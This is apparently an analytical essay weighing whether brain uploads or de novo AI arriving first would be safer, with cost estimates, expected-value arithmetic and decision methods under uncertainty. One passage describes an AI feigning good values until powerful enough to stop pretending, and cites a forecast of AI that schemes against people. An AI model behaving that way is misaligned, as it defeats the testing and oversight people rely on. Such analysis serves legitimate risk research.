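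Salamon calculated that a four-year lead would give uploads 4,000 subjective years, but at five times human speed it would give them 20. Each upload would cost $1.4 billion over those four years. If the world has the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, as the author expects, 1% of them could run 50 uploads. Together they would do about 250 years of thinking per calendar year, roughly as much as a medium-sized research institute. That would be useful, but far less than the 50,000 years that Bostrom imagined giving a team.

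AI could do most of the same work as uploads for much less. A current AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an hour of an upload's thinking would cost $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at normal speed. A skilled person costs about $200 an hour, so on these figures uploads would be 40 to 200 times more expensive to consult than biological people. Supporters of uploads have argued the opposite, that uploads would be cheaper and AI developers could therefore ask for human judgement far more often.

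The author's prices are for today's chips and could fall a long way, though cheaper computing would make AI cheaper too. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's cognitive work might take roughly a thousandth of the computing power that a detailed simulation needs. Engineers might also train a smaller network to imitate an upload. The author thinks this could work for the next few seconds of the upload's behaviour, but he is much less confident about months or years.

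The cost of uploads compared with AI matters less if a job requires a trusted person. Running costs rule out an economy of uploads for some time, but a large government could afford twenty of them as overseers, at about $7 billion a year, if it believed they would help prevent a catastrophe.

They also make uploads less dangerous. An upload who needs 20,000 chips for each copy can't quietly make a million copies of herself or outthink a government by a factor of a thousand. In Bostrom's formula, this lowers *e*, the risk from the arrival of uploads. But it also weakens the main reasons for expecting uploads to lower *b*, the risk from later AI.

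### A copied person or a tested AI

The author doubts that an upload would be more trustworthy than an AI, partly because small chemical changes have large effects on people. Benzodiazepines impair memory, and variation in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation whose neurons changed according to slightly wrong rules might be like someone on a drug that never wears off. He thinks the first uploads could easily be "effectively drunk or insane".

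Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, similarly argues that uploads would not be aligned with humans or with other uploads, because humans are not aligned with one another. Researchers can also see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a living brain, and they will have spent far more effort designing and testing AI than uploads.

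The best reply is that an AI's values may be harder to verify than the author assumes. An AI that wants something its makers would hate has a good reason to behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending, so passing a test may reveal little. Experience with language models also may not carry over to later systems. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will be a different type that schemes against people and isn't "even 'slightly nice'". This forecast is contested, and the essay describes researchers who work on language models as far more optimistic.

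An upload could pretend too, but testers would have a better idea of what she might want, and they could study the life she led before the scan. She would also be software, so researchers could record every simulated neuron, though they would have had less practice at interpreting the recordings.

Whether AIs or uploads are safer depends on how well each can be tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all AIs and a tenth of all uploads would be dangerous if they had power, and that safe minds always pass the tests. If testing catches only 10% of the dangerous AIs, 47% of the AIs that pass are dangerous. If it catches half of the dangerous uploads, about 5% of the uploads that pass are dangerous. But if testing catches 99% of the dangerous AIs, only 1% of the AIs that pass are dangerous, which makes them the safer choice. The author's view is therefore reasonable for someone who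 expects AI testing to become very good. The case for uploads also requires good tests, because a copying error could make a kind person dangerous.

### A base for superintelligence and a record of values

Some people hope to start with a faithful upload and gradually make her superintelligent. The author thinks a synthetic AI would be a better starting point, because engineers at least control its architecture. Even a common drug can alter someone's personality, and making an upload vastly more intelligent would be a much bigger intervention, with effects that would be hard to interpret.

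Controlling a neural network's architecture doesn't mean controlling its values, whereas an upload would at least start with values that people recognise. A stronger view, which its proposer calls strong upload necessity, is that the only way to construct a perfectly aligned successor to a person is to emulate that person. The proposer thinks there is a decent chance that this is true for nearly everyone. But perfect alignment with one person is a very high standard, and an AI that fell somewhat short of it might still bring about an excellent future. An upload who met that standard might also bring about a poor future for everyone else.

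The author's more convincing objection is that uploads would have to compete with de novo AI, which would already exist and would be cheaper and easier to improve. Everyone would have to stop improving that AI while researchers slowly enhanced an upload, which he thinks is unlikely without a worldwide halt.

A more modest proposal is to study an upload as a working example of human values. The author doubts this is necessary, because language models have already learned a great deal about human morality from text, and researchers can interview living people, whereas uploading would kill them. If people's values differ a lot, one upload would be a poor sample, and a larger sample would require destroying more brains.

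Supporters could answer that an AI can know what people value without caring about it, and that interviews don't show what someone would think after years of reflection. With an upload, researchers could run an experiment that is impossible with a living person: start her repeatedly from the same saved state, give her different arguments each time, and see which conclusions recurred. This is an advantage, but the results would probably come too late to help with the first powerful AI. At five times human speed, ten subjective years of reflection would take two years and cost about $700 million, and nobody could easily check that an emulation still thought like the original person after so long.

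There may also be a cheaper way to get something similar to an upload. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training an AI to imitate a particular human, without scanning anyone's brain. According to the post, the biggest obstacle is making sure the AI has to predict only the person and not the outside world, which would require a very carefully constructed training environment. One participant in the discussion prefers this plan because the mind that gained power would be a model of him and not "an external alien thing". If the plan worked, it would provide the main benefit of uploading much sooner. Benson-Tilsen's objection still applies, since a good imitation of someone's behaviour may not work internally the way that person does.

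### Uploads during a halt

The author can't see how uploads would matter if AI development continued freely, because AI would be more capable and far cheaper by the time they arrived. The best case he can find is that governments recognise the danger after reaching AGI, halt further development, and use the time to create uploads. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists a global pause and enhanced human labour, possibly through emulation, among the milestones that could help make alignment feasible, but the memo's case for uploads depends on there being a pause.

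Such a halt would be difficult to design. It would have to stop companies from building stronger AI while letting existing AI help with brain research, since the one-year timetable depends on that help. If governments enforced the halt by restricting large clusters of chips, they would have to exempt every upload, and anyone with an exemption would have 20,000 chips that could train an AI instead.

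The halt must also last long enough for the uploads to do something. Suppose it has the same chance of collapsing every month and lasts a year on average, and uploads take a year to build. Then there is a 37% chance that it is still in force when they arrive. If it is, it will last another year on average, which gives each upload five subjective years. If the halt instead lasts ten years on average, the chance rises to 90% and each upload can expect 50 subjective years. But such a halt would also give biological researchers an extra ten years, and there could be thousands of them, so most of the benefit might come from the halt itself.

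### How $100 million becomes 0.3 basis points per billion

To decide whether to fund emulation now, the author asks how much sooner uploads would arrive after AGI if someone spent $100 million on emulation before AGI. He guesses how many months all the emulation work done before AGI would save, then multiplies that by the share of the work the $100 million would pay for.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Share paid for by the $100 million | Saved by the whole field | Saved by the $100 million |
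|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

He uses a saving of 0.3 months, or about nine days. It is small because he thinks the slowest step, learning how neurons change, requires AI that is close to AGI. He says mouse scanning can happen at the same time, so it wouldn't cause a delay. This seems to conflict with his timetable, in which testing on mice takes another two to four months after that step. A laboratory that had already perfected its scanning methods might save more than nine days.

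Arriving sooner matters only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the uploads were ready. Let *h* be the chance per month that it collapses, *T* the number of months that uploads take without the extra money, and Δ the number of months the money saves. The chance that the halt is still in force after *t* months is e^(−*ht*), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the risk in Bostrom's formula. The chance that it collapses during the time saved is

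e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)) − e^(−*hT*) ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*).

The approximation works because Δ is small. If *h* is very low, the halt will almost certainly last long enough anyway, and if *h* is very high, it will collapse long before the uploads are ready. To find the value in between that makes the money most useful, differentiate with respect to *h*, which gives Δe^(−*hT*)(1 − *hT*). This is zero when *h* = 1/*T*, so the halt should last on average exactly as long as the uploads take to build. The chance that the money makes the difference is then

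Δ/(e*T*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

The author lowers this to 0.3%, because the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length. The formula shows how pessimistic that is.

| Average length of the halt | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.18% |
| 6 months | 0.68% |
| 1 year | 0.92% |
| 2 years | 0.76% |
| 5 years | 0.41% |
| 10 years | 0.23% |

Any average halt between about four months and seven years gives at least 0.3%, so his figure is slightly harsh for someone who expects a year or two.

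He then gives a 10% chance that uploads are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would add safety that nobody could get more cheaply. If they are, he gives a 10% chance that world politics allows a halt. Together these make 1%. Finally, he supposes that in such a world, having uploads before the halt collapses lowers existential risk by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a cut of ten percentage points, which he considers generous. The $100 million therefore reduces risk by

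1% × 0.3% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points,

or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Because he expects diminishing returns, the first $10 million does better, at 1.5 basis points per billion, while a $1 billion programme manages only 0.05. He thinks the small investment might be worthwhile and the large one clearly isn't.

### Changing the guesses

The two 10% guesses are not based on data, and the result is proportional to each. This table shows the result, in basis points per billion dollars, when those two guesses vary and everything else stays the same.

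| | 1% chance of a halt | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1% chance that uploads are useful** | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| **10%** | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| **50%** | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The highest figure is 2,500 times the lowest. Someone who agreed with *Foom & Doom 2* about AI might well choose the bottom row, and someone who thought governments would never cooperate would choose the left column. If the 0.3% also rises to the formula's maximum of 0.9%, the most favourable result is about 23 basis points per billion dollars, so $100 million would still lower existential risk by only 0.023 percentage points.

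A small reduction in risk can still be valuable. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the author's estimated reduction of 0.03 basis points for $100 million would save 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,200 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more to prevent a death. So the author's verdict is mainly that other ways of reducing existential risk are better.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AGI arrives late enough for uploads to come first. Suppose $100 million raised the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point, and that uploads coming first lowered existential risk by the same 1,000 basis points. The expected benefit would be one basis point, more than 30 times the calculation's total. Both effect sizes are invented, and many people would dispute the second. But anyone who takes the later AGI forecasts seriously could find that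 most of the value of funding emulation comes from this omitted case.

He doesn't subtract the harm from spillover either. By his estimate, the same $100 million would make AGI arrive about a day sooner. He calls that negligible, but it may not be when the benefit is only 0.03 basis points. If losing a year of preparation for AGI would raise existential risk by more than about 0.11 percentage points, the harm from the lost day outweighs the benefit of the uploads. Adding the invented basis point for slow AGI to the benefit raises that threshold to nearly four percentage points.

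## Estimating the chance of a very good future when the probabilities are guesses

Most people who have compared uploads first with AI first have said which they prefer without giving a probability for either. One participant in a 2010 online discussion wrote that a good outcome seemed substantially more likely starting from whole brain emulation than from friendly AI, mainly because they doubted that people today could make AI friendly. Another comment that year reported that staff at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute agreed that uploads first would probably mean less existential risk, although further analysis might easily change this view. Salamon called uploads first "probably better" in her 2011 talk, and Bostrom found the answer very unclear in 2014.

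There are too few estimates to compare the chance of a very good future under the two orders of arrival. The 2011 workshop's 14% chance of a "win" was for de novo AI coming first, and there is no equivalent estimate for uploads coming first. Eth, who thinks uploads first would be safer, estimated how likely that order is. In a comment on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, he put the chance that emulation arrives before any other kind of AGI at about 3%, and the chance that it does so by 2053 at about 1%.

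Someone then reminded him that the market was conditional on there being no AGI before 2053. If he thought there was a 10% chance of reaching 2053 without AGI, his 1% estimate would rise to roughly 10% under that condition. Any claim about what happens "if uploads come first" needs the same care.

### When uploads are a sign of a safer world

One reply to the 2010 claim pointed out that the risk if uploads come first is very different from the effect of trying to make them come first. Some of the uncertainty is about which technologies and algorithms are possible, which effort can't change, and the rest is about what effort can achieve.

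Uploads would arrive first mainly in worlds where AI proved very hard to build or governments restrained it. Those worlds might be safer anyway, because people would have had more time to prepare or would already have shown that they could cooperate. The invented numbers below describe two kinds of world. In both, uploads coming first lowers the chance of a very good future by five percentage points.

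| | AI is easy and unrestrained | AI is hard or restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world is like this | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that uploads come first | 1% | 30% |
| Very good future if AI comes first | 30% | 60% |
| Very good future if uploads come first | 25% | 55% |

Uploads come first in 6.8% of all cases, and almost nine in ten of those cases are in the second kind of world. The overall chance of a very good future is therefore 51% when uploads come first and 35% when AI does. Uploads coming first lowers the chance in both kinds of world, although these two figures alone would suggest that it helps a great deal. In the first kind of world, a funder who made uploads come first would lower the chance from 30% to 25%.

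The bias can also run the other way. If uploads came first mostly because governments at war had funded crash programmes, any bad outcomes that followed might be due to the wars rather than the uploads. A fair comparison holds the kind of world fixed and changes only the order. It then gives most weight to worlds where the two technologies would have arrived at about the same time, since those are the worlds where effort could change the order.

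### Survival and the value of what survives

A path can be safer and still lead to a worse future on average. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the expected value of the future as roughly *S* × *F*. *S*, for surviving, is the probability that no event this century makes a nearly worthless future almost certain. *F*, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

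Take the earlier example in which humanity has a 67.5% chance of surviving if uploads come first and a 60% chance if AI does. Suppose that survivors reach half of the best attainable value after uploads and 60% of it after AI. Then

uploads first: 67.5% × 0.5 = 33.75%

AI first: 60% × 0.6 = 36%.

Uploads first is safer, but AI first is better on average. Nobody knows which path has the higher *F*. Competition might wear away much of what makes uploads' lives good, and AI that never harms anyone might still serve only the company that owns it.

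A small difference in the value survivors achieve would be enough to cancel the survival advantage of uploads first. Since 60 divided by 67.5 is about 0.89, uploads first is better only if its survivors achieve more than about 89% of the value that survivors of AI first would. If survivors of AI first would achieve 10% of the best attainable value, survivors of uploads first would have to achieve more than about 8.9%. No one can estimate the value of the distant future precisely enough to detect that difference of 1.1 percentage points.

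MacAskill (2025) considers values of *F* this low plausible in *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes Forethought's paper. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects survivors to reach less than 10% of the best feasible value. With exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk to survival would add 2% of the value of the best future, while removing the whole shortfall in flourishing would add 72%, 36 times as much. His low estimate of *F* depends on a very demanding standard, by which he argues that a society free of today's worst problems might still be far below the best that people could achieve. Someone who thinks such a society would be close to the best possible should put *F* much higher and care mostly about survival.

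Each loss must also lower only one of the two factors. A permanent tyranny of uploads, worth a tenth of the best future, is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, but Forethought counts it as survival with a low *F* because its *S* excludes only futures within a tenth of a percentage point of worthless. The multiplication above therefore treats 67.5% and 60% as the chances of avoiding a nearly worthless future.

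An average value is also different from a chance of utopia. An *F* of 50% could mean equal chances of the best future and a nearly worthless one, or the certainty of a half-good one. MacAskill calls a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90% of the best feasible value. If survivors reached that level 20% of the time after uploads and 40% of the time after AI, the chance of eutopia would be 13.5% for uploads first and 24% for AI first.

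*S* and *F* are probably linked as well. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run, with an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk, so *F* averages 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 38 to 2 that the world is badly run, and expected *F* falls to 1.9%. If uploads prevented an AI catastrophe, the future they saved might therefore be worth much less than it first appears.

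The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* involves the opposite kind of selection. It finds most of the value of early funding in worlds where a global halt to AI gives uploads time to arrive. Governments that can agree on such a halt may also be unusually good at deciding what to do afterwards, so *F* could be higher than average in those worlds, although that would be true with or without uploads.

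### What a push towards uploads would change

A funder can't choose which technology comes first, only shift the odds. Let *s* be the extra probability that a push makes uploads come first, and *k* the extra probability that it makes neuromorphic AI come first. Assume that both come at the expense of de novo AI. If the chance of survival is 67.5% with uploads first, 50% with neuromorphic AI first and 60% with de novo AI first, the push changes the overall chance by

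0.675*s* + 0.50*k* − 0.60(*s* + *k*) = 0.075*s* − 0.10*k*.

This is positive only if *s* is more than 1.33 times *k*. If a programme adds four percentage points to the chance that uploads come first and two points to the chance that neuromorphic AI does, it raises the chance of survival by 0.1 points. If it adds four points to each, it lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 points, even though uploads first is still the safer order.

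This is how *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* can argue that uploads would be well worth their risks, given the danger from AGI, and still oppose research towards them. If uploads first gave a 90% chance of survival, the push would help whenever *s* was more than a third of *k*. An emulation programme could still fail that test by being more than three times as likely to put neuromorphic AI first as to put uploads first.

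The result also depends on which kind of AI uploads displace. Eth hoped that better neural probes would help uploads overtake neuromorphic AI. Moving one percentage point of probability from neuromorphic AI to uploads raises the chance of survival by 0.175 points, more than twice the gain from moving a point from de novo AI. But if survivors reach only half of the best value after uploads and 60% after de novo AI, as in the reversal above, displacing de novo AI lowers the expected value of the future even when *k* is zero.

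Another point in the 2010 comment about the two institutes is that a transition with plenty of warning will attract people who don't normally plan far ahead. Someone who does plan far ahead may therefore achieve more by preparing for the transition that will come with less warning. Bostrom expected emulation to give more warning than AI, so even someone who hopes that uploads come first has a reason to work on AI safety early.

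### Deciding without agreed probabilities

In another early discussion, two people traced their disagreement to the probability that uploads would make AI safer rather than create more danger. Neither knew how to settle it, but one remarked that they could agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. When people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put in it, they face what is called deep uncertainty. There are several ways to make decisions under deep uncertainty, and they do not all favour the same order.

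The simplest method is to calculate break-even values. It is often easier to judge whether a quantity is above or below some level than to estimate it. With the figures used so far, uploads first gives the better chance of survival if the risk from later AI is below 33.3%. The method's weakness is that each threshold is calculated with everything else held fixed. If survival with uploads first would lead to only 95% as much value as survival with AI first, the threshold for the later risk falls to just under 30%.

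Trying a range of values for an uncertain number shows how much it matters. In the next table, the risk from later AI varies from 15% to 45%, while the risk from uploads stays at 10% and the chance of survival with AI first stays at 60%.

| Risk from later AI | Survival if uploads come first | Difference from AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76.5% | +16.5 points |
| 25% | 67.5% | +7.5 points |
| 33.3% | 60% | none |
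| 45% | 49.5% | −10.5 points |

The range extends above the 40% risk for AI first, because competition among uploads might make the later transition more dangerous. Uploads first could plausibly be much better or clearly worse, so a single figure such as 67.5% gives a false sense of precision.

Varying one number alone can also mislead, because the AI risk depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, both with and without uploads. If uploads always cut the AI risk by three eighths, as in a fall from 40% to 25%, developing uploads first is safer only when the AI risk without them is above about 23%.

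Estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. Anyone who accepts this should prefer AI first unless uploads would be even safer. Bates also warns that averages mislead when the probabilities being multiplied are uncertain by orders of magnitude. For example, if a catastrophe needs three things to go wrong, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average risk is 12.5%. But half of the possible combinations give a risk below 1%, and one in eight gives 73%. The average is still the right figure for someone who has to decide at once and wants the best expected result. The spread shows how much that person could gain by finding out which combination is true.

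Multiplying guesses can also lead to what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, an objection that a reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* raised against that essay. Anyone can make an event look very unlikely by listing many stages it supposedly has to pass through, often because the list leaves out other ways of getting there. Suppose a critic claims that uploads first ends well only if the scan is faithful, the volunteer is decent, nobody edits the copy and the uploads then build safe AI. At 70% each, the chance of success is 24%. But decent uploads might restrain a bad one, or agree never to build AI. A critic of friendly AI could use the same method to make it look just as hopeless.

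### Fault trees

A fault tree helps avoid that mistake by showing the alternatives. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, put the catastrophe at the top of a diagram and worked down through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

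Near the top of their tree, six conditions must all hold. Superintelligence has to be possible, and someone has to build an AI that can improve itself to the point of superintelligence. Attempts to contain it and to make its goals safe both have to fail. The AI must also not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on them. Further down, a whole brain emulation can be the self-improving AI, but only if scanning, translation and simulation all succeed. Neuromorphic AI has its own branch.

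Barrett and Baum also list uploading among the ways to enhance humans, which might help people keep control of an AI that improves slowly. Uploading therefore makes catastrophe more likely in one part of the tree and less likely in another, and leaving out either effect would bias the estimate of its risk. The tree would need extending before it could compare uploads first with AI first, because it covers a single rise to superintelligence and omits both an earlier stage with a world of uploads and the gradual loss of value through competition.

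Barrett and Baum left the probabilities blank because many of them were so uncertain. They were also unsure about parts of the structure, and marked some gates "AND/OR?". A similar doubt applies to uploads. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the selection of volunteers fails and a 20% chance that the check for copying errors fails. If either failure is enough to cause a disaster, the risk is 44%. If disaster requires both, the risk is only 6%. Both would be required if well-chosen uploads would notice a damaged one and a faithful copy of a bad person could be restrained. Knowing which gate is right would help much more than refining the 30% and 20% estimates.

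Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, then used the model to analyse a disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel, partly over whether an AI could give itself values that humans would find desirable. Baum and colleagues found that accounting for differences between experts can greatly change the estimated risk.

### Sets of probabilities and options that do well in most cases

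A decision maker can keep every set of probabilities she finds reasonable, instead of averaging such experts' estimates, and work out which option is best under each. The table gives three invented sets.

| | Risk if AI comes first | Risk from uploads | Risk from later AI | Survival, AI first | Survival, uploads first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 80% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| Middle | 40% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 67.5% |
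| Hopeful | 10% | 10% | 5% | 90% | 85.5% |

One cautious rule is to prefer an option only if it is better on every view in the set. This rule doesn't settle the choice here, because AI first is better on the hopeful view. Another rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. That is uploads first, whose lowest chance of a very good future is 45%, against 20% for AI first. But worst-case rules depend heavily on the gloomiest view. If she added a view on which uploads had an 85% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, the worst case for uploads first would drop to 15% or less, and she would have to choose AI first under this rule.

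It usually makes more sense to apply these methods to things people can do. The next table shows how much a large emulation programme and AI safety research would each change the chance of survival in three scenarios, in percentage points. The first row uses the formula for *s* and *k*, with *s* at 0, 20 and 10 points and *k* at 1, 4 and 20. The numbers in the second row are invented.

| | AGI soon | AGI late, little spillover | AGI late, much spillover |
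|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation programme | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.25 |
| AI safety research | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The emulation programme is the best choice in one scenario and does harm in the other two, while safety research helps in all three. Choosing safety research would leave a funder at most 0.7 points behind the better option, compared with up to 1.65 points for choosing emulation. Emulation could win with other numbers, but there is reason to expect safety research to help across scenarios, because powerful AI will probably arrive eventually on both paths and someone will have to make it safe. Better computer security could also help on both paths, because both uploads and AI could run on stolen machines.

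### Finding out before paying

Sometimes the best option is to learn more first. Suppose that AGI will come late, and that a funder thinks little spillover and much spillover are equally likely. Paying for the emulation programme would lower the chance of survival by an average of 0.075 points, so she should not do it. But if she could first find out how much spillover there would be, she would fund the programme only if there would be little, for an average gain of 0.55 points. A study that was right 80% of the time would still yield an average gain of about 0.3 points. Such a study could be a much better use of her money than the programme, provided that it did not reveal how to build neuromorphic AI.

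On MacAskill's figures, the shortfall in flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. He notes that it would be almost 10,000 times as large if the chance of survival were 99% and *F* were 1%, so he thinks better estimates of the two numbers would be very valuable for setting priorities.

People in the 2010 discussion had already suggested working on friendly AI first in case it turned out to be easy. If it did, nobody would need uploads for safety, and if it didn't, the attempt would give a better idea of the risk of developing AI first. This is sensible only if the attempt doesn't speed up dangerous AI and there is time to change course. Emulation takes decades to develop, so a funder who waited ten years for the answer might find that uploads could no longer arrive first.

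### How moral priorities change the ranking

Even with better estimates, people would disagree about what to count. Some care much more about preventing terrible suffering than about creating happiness. For them, extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and a small chance of a future filled with such suffering can outweigh a large increase in the chance of survival.

Suppose survivors on both paths reach an average of 60% of the best value, so uploads first leads by 40.5% to 36%. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a future full of suffering after uploads and a 0.5% chance after AI, and that such a future is as bad as the best one is good. If suffering counts the same as happiness, these risks reduce the lead from 4.5 points to 3. If it counts three times as much, the lead disappears. MacAskill estimates, in what he calls a draft, that someone unsure which moral view is right should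 give bad things like suffering about four to ten times as much weight as good things. Any weight in that range makes AI first the better choice in this example.

The 2% and 0.5% reflect a common worry that a cruel upload might want to hurt people, while an indifferent AI would only kill them. In a later online discussion, someone argued that the opposite might be true. The AIs that would create something worse than extinction may be near misses, designs very close to friendly AI that care about human minds but get something important wrong. A failed attempt at friendly AI would be more likely to produce such a design than a project that gave no thought to human values. If the two percentages were swapped, extra weight on suffering would strengthen the case for uploads first. Another participant wanted the near-miss argument developed further, and nobody in the discussion estimated how common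 near misses would be.

Giving priority to people alive now changes the ranking differently. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to them generally favour work on survival. A person alive today could have a long and happy life in a future that reached only half of its potential, so raising *F* from 50% to 60% matters much less to her than raising her chance of surviving from 60% to 67.5%. Uploads first would therefore rank higher, although it ranked lower when the value of the whole future counted.

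However, she also has to live long enough to benefit. Suppose that 1% of people die each year, which is Bostrom's figure, and that technology to prevent these deaths arrives only after the last dangerous transition. If uploads first delayed that transition by 20 years, about 18% of the people alive today would die in the meantime, and each person's chance of reaching the good future would fall from 67.5% to about 55%, below the 60% for AI first. The two options give the same chance when the delay is just under 12 years. If uploaded researchers found cures for ageing soon after they arrived, the delay would reduce each person's chance much less.
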